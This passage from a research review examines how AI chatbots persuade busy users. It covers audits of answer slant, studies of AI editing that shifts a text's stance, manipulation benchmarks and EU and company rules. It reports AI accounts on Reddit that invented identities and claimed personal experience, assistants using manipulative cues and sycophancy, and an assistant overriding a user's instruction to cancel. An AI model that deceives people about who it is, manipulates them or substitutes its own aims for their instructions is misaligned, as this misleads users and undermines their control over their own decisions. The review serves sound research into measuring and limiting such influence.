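With memory on, the answers may have leaned slightly towards the user's own party. The estimate was 0.08 standard deviations of the answers' slant, not of people's opinions (p = 0.07). If a slant like this persuades people, it will mostly push Democrats and Republicans apart. The average opinion would hardly move, so researchers would have to measure the two parties separately to detect the effect.

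The extension asked the questions, so the audit shows what ChatGPT would say to these users but not how often they ask. Its results can also become outdated quickly. Before the election, 78% of the answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a source of official voting information, but a week after the election none did. The researchers describe their figures as preliminary.

### The Reddit experiment

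Covert experiments can reach people who never signed up for a study. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that moderators later released.

The software generated 16 possible replies to each post, had a language model choose the best, and posted that one after a random delay. In one condition, the software also tailored the replies to the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which other models had inferred from the user's past posts.

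This experiment didn't measure incidental persuasion as defined here, since the users had come to argue about the topic and didn't know they were dealing with an AI. But nobody paid them to read the comments or required them to reply, so the experiment avoids a major weakness of the survey experiments.

It also revealed tactics that an ordinary study would probably not have allowed. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 42.9% of the AI's comments claimed an identity, such as a profession or a history of trauma, and 64.7% appealed to first-hand experience, which an AI doesn't have. Counter-arguments by people on the forum relied less on authority and were less adversarial.

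The comments provide much less evidence of how persuasive the AI was. Users on the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, and publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 per account. In one way, a delta is better evidence of persuasion than a survey answer, because nobody prompted the user to give it. But it doesn't measure how much the user's view changed or for how long, and it doesn't cover people who read the exchange without commenting. A count of deltas also doesn't show how many the same posters would have awarded if all the replies had come from humans. The released data don't identify the model or condition behind each comment, so other researchers can't use them to test whether tailoring helped.

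Moderators and users objected to the secret automation, the invented identities and the profiling of people who had not consented. The AI accounts had also reportedly been instructed not to prioritise ethical considerations. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, and the lead researcher received a formal warning.

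According to Jaidka and Ahmed's own timeline, the experiment had finished before the backlash, although they describe it as halted afterwards. The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the study ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April, so nobody on the forum could have withdrawn while the experiment was running.

A study of covert persuasion has to conceal which way the AI leans, because telling people can halve its effect. But participants can still know they are in a study. Researchers can recruit people who have agreed in advance to be deceived, as Salvi and colleagues did, though this makes the study somewhat less realistic. A debriefing may not undo the persuasion, so researchers have good reason to avoid topics where a lasting change of mind could harm someone.

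### Weak influence or weak measurement

AI is persuasive in experiments, but Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of it working outside studies, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency in the world has access to it. One reason, according to Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, is that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news however much AI produces, and that durably changing public opinion at scale will remain difficult.

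The 2026 midterms seem to support them. Spending on AI-generated ads rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. Republicans sponsored most of the ads, but Democrats won easily. Three China-linked groups of accounts on X got attention mostly from their own circles.

But an election result is a very poor measure of persuasion, because nobody knows how the vote would have gone without the advertisements. Republicans might have lost by more. And most of this money paid for videos, from which we can learn little about a chatbot that talks with its users.

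Polls could easily miss a 1-point change too, because a typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Even a randomised experiment needs about 39,000 people in each group to detect a 1-point difference when opinion is evenly split, if it doesn't adjust for earlier answers. The absence of a visible effect is therefore good evidence that AI hasn't moved a large share of voters by 10 or 20 points, but almost no evidence against a 1-point shift.

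Some influence may also have gone undetected. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist, told CNA that some attempts to sway the midterms may come to light only much later, and that targeted people have an incentive to keep quiet. This is a fair warning, but it isn't evidence that AI had an effect, since someone could say the same after any election where no influence was found.

A slant shared by all users of a popular assistant would be even harder to detect, because there would be no similar group without it to compare them with. Researchers would need to vary the slant at random, as Kalla did.

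The two sides of the dispute are partly talking about different steps: starting a conversation with an AI and being persuaded by it. The donations and petition signatures described earlier show that AI can change what people do, at least when researchers arrange the conversation, so its effects are unlikely to be limited to survey answers. The advertising and texting figures show that very few people start such a conversation when a campaign invites them to. Weak influence is therefore a good explanation for the lack of visible effects from openly persuasive chatbots, and the influence is weak mostly because so few people start the conversation.

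For covert persuasion, both explanations remain possible. Kalla's experiment is much better evidence than an election result because it had a control group, and it makes a large effect on that policy unlikely. But if the true effect is 0.034 SD, an experiment would need about 13,600 people in each group to detect it reliably, or about 4,900 if it had a good measure of their earlier attitudes. An experiment with about 1,050 people in each group can't distinguish an effect that small from no effect.

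## Tests without human participants, and evaluation standards

Companies release new models faster than researchers can run an eight-week field experiment on each one, so many tests use no human participants and assess only what the AI writes. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they don't measure whether the AI changes anyone's mind.

### Persuading a simulated user

In MakeMePay, a test from OpenAI, one model tries to get money out of another model that plays a person. The score is the share of conversations in which the simulated person pays.

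Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried a version of OpenAI's simulated test on real people. They were mainly testing a tutorial on how language models work, but their control group, which watched a video about the history of AI instead, provides a rough check on the simulation. Of the people in that group whom an AI asked for money, 32.4% agreed to pay. The researchers compare this with success rates of up to 57% in the simulation and suggest that tests between AIs may overestimate how easily people are persuaded.

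The control group had 133 people spread over three scenarios, so probably about 44 of them faced the request for money. A group that size gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 46%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But 57% was the top of OpenAI's range, and the video had lowered people's trust in AI, both of which would widen the gap. On the other hand, participants knew they wouldn't lose any real money, which probably made it easier to say yes. The overestimate seems real for this scenario, but one comparison isn't enough to determine how much to discount other simulated results.

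Simulated users can also change how the persuader behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial dialogues, the AI used manipulative cues more often than it did with real participants, probably because the simulated ones behaved differently.

A simulated user is an especially poor stand-in for a busy person because it receives every word of every reply and has no other task, such as writing a letter or driving. Researchers could tell the model playing the user to act like a distracted driver, but the result would depend on how that model portrays distraction. Simulated users may still be useful for comparing versions of a model if the versions that persuade them best also persuade people best. To check this, researchers would need to test several models on both simulated users and people.

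### Scoring transcripts for manipulation

A second kind of test scores what the AI writes without measuring whether it persuades anyone. DarkBench, by Kran and colleagues (2025), gives a model single prompts and checks the replies for manipulative patterns, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and tactics for keeping users in the conversation.

Akbulut and colleagues used a similar method on real conversations. A language model judged whether each reply contained any of their eight manipulative cues, and the researchers checked its judgements against 5,401 human ratings. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when they told the AI to use the cues, and in 8.8% when they gave it only the goal of changing people's minds. But on public policy, the only subject for which they counted cues, the two versions did not detectably differ in their effect on beliefs or behaviour.

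People changed their views less often in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged a group. The researchers didn't assign these cues at random, so this doesn't show that appeals to guilt backfire. The AI may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

A transcript score is still useful, because manipulating people is wrong even when it fails. But it can overstate or understate an assistant's influence on a busy user. A false claim of urgency counts in full even if she never reads it, and an assistant can steer her without using any of the listed cues. The bookshop chatbot's flat descriptions of rival books might well score zero, as might a writing assistant that only ever suggests arguments against standardised tests.

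### Checking whether an AI changes the stance of a text

Suppose the teacher writes her own letter and asks an AI only to improve the wording. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Hasso Plattner Institute tested whether this kind of editing changes a text's stance. They gave nine language models human-written texts on 13 contested topics, such as gun control and feminism, and told them to improve a post or turn an argument into a post while preserving its meaning.

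Five classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with texts that people had labelled. The researchers combined the five scores into one and calculated

Bias = score of the AI's version − score of the original

If a post scores 0.60 and the AI's version scores 0.70, the bias is 0.10. The researchers averaged this bias over posts on both sides of a topic. They excluded rewrites that switched sides, since few users would publish those. Including them gave similar results.

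All nine models introduced biases, mostly in similar directions. When Google's Gemma 3 improved social media posts, for example, it shifted them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism.

The scores measure how confident the classifiers are, which isn't quite the same as how strong an opinion is. Clearer writing could make the classifiers more confident, but it would push the scores of posts for and against a topic in opposite directions, so the effect would roughly cancel out. Tone is harder to rule out. If the models make every post more upbeat, and the classifiers associate upbeat language with support, the scores could show a bias even though the posts' positions haven't changed. The scores did move in the expected directions when the researchers gave the models an ideology to adopt, which shows that they detect real slants, but they might also reflect tone.

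Asking each model for its opinion would be simpler but is a poor substitute, because the correlation between the opinions the models expressed and the biases they introduced was only 0.41. For example, the models spoke favourably of atheism but tended to shift other people's posts against it.

The audit had no human participants, so it can't show whether the teacher would notice the new wording, accept it or come to agree with it. But people use AI to polish their writing while thinking about something else, and the audit measures the slant in the text they would receive. To estimate the effect on users, researchers would also need to know how many accept such edits and how much the edits change their views.

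#### What happens when the posts spread

Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled how edited posts might affect a whole social network. In their model, people repeatedly average their original opinion with the opinions they see in other people's posts. The weight they give their original opinion is λ, and 1 − m is how strongly the AI pulls each post towards its own position. If everyone uses the AI, is equally stubborn and influences others as much as others influence them,

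Long-run shift in average opinion = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × one-off bias

The one-off bias is the average change the AI would make to people's original opinions. With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.9, the long-run shift is about 1.9 times as large as this bias. In simulations based on real networks, the shift was up to 8.9 times as large.

This amplification depends on people paying attention. If they scroll past half the posts and shift that weight to their original opinions, the weight on other people's posts falls from 0.7 to 0.35, λ rises to 0.65, and the long-run shift is only about half the one-off bias. The simulations show what could happen if people influence one another as the model assumes, but they aren't evidence that it has happened.

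#### A slant from one instruction

The researchers also recreated "Explain this post", a feature on X that uses the chatbot Grok to add context to posts. They used it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. The share of Grok's claims that supported the post was 35% for pro-choice posts and more than half for pro-life posts.

They then removed X's instructions to Grok one at a time. When they removed the instruction to challenge mainstream narratives, they found no significant imbalance in either direction. An audit of the model without the product's instructions would therefore have missed most of this slant.

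### What developers and the EU require

None of the main company frameworks or EU rules appears to require a test on users who are engaged in another task.

OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities originally included persuasion, but version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), removed it from the capabilities the company tracks. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company instead addresses persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Persuasion also isn't one of the current "research categories", the capabilities for which OpenAI is still developing tests. The company still used the framework in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) applied the framework's cybersecurity threshold to an upcoming model.

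OpenAI said it made the change because persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi disputes this in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, citing the most serious persuasion level in version 1, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief. But restoring that level would do little for the teacher, because it depends on how far an AI can move one person rather than how many people it reaches. An assistant that moved millions of people by one point each would fall far below it.

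Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a capability level for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the level covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes contexts. Google DeepMind (2026) called the level "exploratory" in March, and version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* still lists harmful manipulation as a form of misuse. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk dates this version to April 2026 and objects that the framework relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability. Because the level is defined in terms of misuse, an unintended slant would probably fall outside it.

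DeepMind tests manipulation on people, using the methods that Akbulut and colleagues describe. Some participants believed they were trying out an investment or health platform, so the AI was steering a decision they thought they had come to make, which is close to incidental persuasion. But the researchers did not give participants a separate task or vary how much attention they could pay. They also barred participants in the public policy experiments from leaving the browser window, to keep them from discovering that the charities were fictitious.

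The AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health, and results in India usually differed from those in the UK and the US. The researchers conclude that companies should test models in the settings where people will use them. The same reasoning supports testing models on users who are doing something else.

#### The EU rules

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that lead people to make a decision "they would not have otherwise taken" and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. According to Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, the ban became enforceable in August 2025, applies even without intent, and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover. Whether the ban applies depends on the AI's effect on people, but Article 5 doesn't prescribe any experiment to measure that effect, including on users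 who are doing something else.

Tappin also points out that neither the Act nor its guidelines seem to specify what "otherwise" means. In the bookshop experiment, the size of the effect depended on the comparison. The persuasive chatbot led 39 more people in 100 to choose a sponsored book than the search page did, but only 34 more than the chatbot that merely listed the sponsored book first. Compared with a pushy human bookseller, it might have made no difference. Choosing a $7 book is unlikely to count as significant harm, but a court would also have to decide what "otherwise" means if the product were a loan.

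Article 50 requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Tsirtsis and colleagues explain that organisations must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission's 2026 guidelines explain how to carry out these duties. Companies could comply with both duties without measuring persuasion, and notices that only identify an AI did not reduce persuasion in the disclosure trials.

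The Act also requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks". Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that slanting a user's text would count as one. The Act has stricter rules for systems intended to influence voting, but a writing assistant with an accidental slant is not intended to do that.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also covers harmful manipulation. According to Akbulut and colleagues, both the code and the Act define it mainly by its harmful outcomes. This definition gives companies a reason to test their models on people, because a transcript can't show an outcome, but it doesn't specify what those people should be doing during the test.

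### When is a shift harmful?

Even a perfect measurement of how much an AI persuades people doesn't show whether the persuasion is bad. Someone who learns what a policy would cost may have good reason to change her mind.

*DeliberationBench* uses deliberative polls as a standard. In such a poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced information, have them discuss the issues in small groups and put questions to experts, and then survey them again. This standard is appealing because people who disagree about a policy might still agree that this is a fair way to form an opinion about it.

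The researchers took 65 proposals on taxes, climate policy, voting and how chatbots should behave from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Each of 4,088 Americans rated a group of related proposals, talked to one of six AI models, and rated the proposals again. Three-quarters discussed the proposals with the AI, which had no instruction to persuade them, and the rest talked to it about travel.

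For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after the AI conversations with the average change in the original poll. These changes were positively correlated for the political questions (p = 0.02) and the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01), but were not significantly correlated among people who had talked about travel. The researchers attribute the result to discussing the issue, but the travel group was only a third as large, so a correlation there would have been harder to detect.

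A correlation can also fail to reveal a general slant. If an AI moved the average answer to every proposal an extra half-point in the same direction, the correlation would be the same. Researchers should also report how much larger or smaller the AI's shifts were than the poll's.

The polls also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, by 0.31 points on a 0–10 scale, but the AI conversations didn't. The researchers suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, though they didn't test this.

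The researchers also don't want developers to train models to match the polls, since an AI might sometimes inform people better than a poll does. Polls go out of date, too, so the researchers left out immigration, where the relevant facts had changed since the last poll.

Agreement with a deliberative poll is weaker evidence of good influence when users are busy than when they have come to discuss the topic. These polls have authority because participants think about the arguments, but the benchmark checks only where opinions end up. If a writing assistant moved the teacher in the same direction as a poll, the benchmark would count her as well influenced even if she had barely considered the issue.

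#### Compared with what?

Tappin argues that whether a chatbot is harmful depends on what people would have done without it. In one experiment he cites, fifteen minutes with GPT-3 reduced loneliness compared with watching YouTube or sitting alone, but did about as well as talking to a stranger online. Similarly, studies have found that people learn more from a chatbot than from no research at all, but about as much as from searching the web themselves.

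Suppose the slanted assistant moves the teacher 4 points against testing compared with a neutral one. If she would otherwise have written the letter without help, 4 points may be a fair estimate of the assistant's effect on her. But if she would otherwise have looked for arguments on a campaign group's website and moved 6 points, using the assistant leaves her 2 points less opposed to testing than she would have been.

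Exposure also matters. Someone who asks a chatbot about a ballot measure might otherwise have seen a campaign advert, but someone who asks for a recipe would probably have seen nothing political. A political aside in the recipe may therefore add to the persuasion that user encounters, even if it is milder than an advert.

To find out what chatbots replace, Tappin suggests methods from social media research, such as time-use diaries and experiments in which people stop using a product for a while. He warns that the alternatives may change as more people adopt AI. For example, the friend someone would have called may be busy talking to a chatbot.

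One objection is that manipulation can be wrong even when the alternative is no better. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as a harm in itself. If a chatbot tells a woman the same lie a salesman would have told to sell her the same insurance, it hasn't changed what she buys, but it has still deceived her. Tappin partly accepts this, because he thinks chatbots should do better than the average political advert. His argument is strongest as an account of how much harm AI adds, but it doesn't establish which methods an AI may use.

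### What a study should report

Measuring only whether users finish their task can miss an important kind of influence. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) reports an experiment with 360 people on what happens when an assistant acts on its picture of a user instead of her current instruction. When the instruction was to cancel but the AI wrote a letter that only asked for a suspension, 75.0% of people sent it. Eleven of them still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. A company that counted only sent letters would have noticed almost no problem. Researchers need to record what users asked for, what they sent and what they wanted at the end, to distinguish users who changed their minds from those who missed the substitution.

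The table lists what readers need in order to interpret a study of busy users.

| Item | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| User's task | What the user came to do, and whether the AI was steering that task or something beside it | People who ask for help with a choice are probably easier to steer on that choice than on an unrelated opinion |
| Attention | Any second activity, how demanding it was, and whom the researchers excluded for inattention | Distraction can increase or reduce persuasion, and excluding distracted people hides its effect |
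| Exposure | How many users the persuasive content reached, how often and for how long, alongside the effect on everyone assigned | A small average can mean a strong effect on a few users or a weak effect on all of them |
| Control | What the comparison group used, how slanted that was, and what users would normally have used | The choice of comparison can change the size of an effect and even its direction |
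| Outcome | Whether the study measured a belief, attitude, intention, choice or costly action, and in what units | An AI can change what people do without changing what they think, and the reverse |
| Awareness | What notice users received, whether they noticed the steering, which direction they named, and how an unsteered group answered | Without the unsteered group, lucky guesses look like detection |
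| Persistence | When the researchers measured the effect, and how much remained at a later date | Much of an effect can fade within a month, while repeated use might add to it |
| Model version | The exact model, the dates of the test and the full instructions it received | Versions with the same name can differ in persuasiveness, and one instruction can create a slant |
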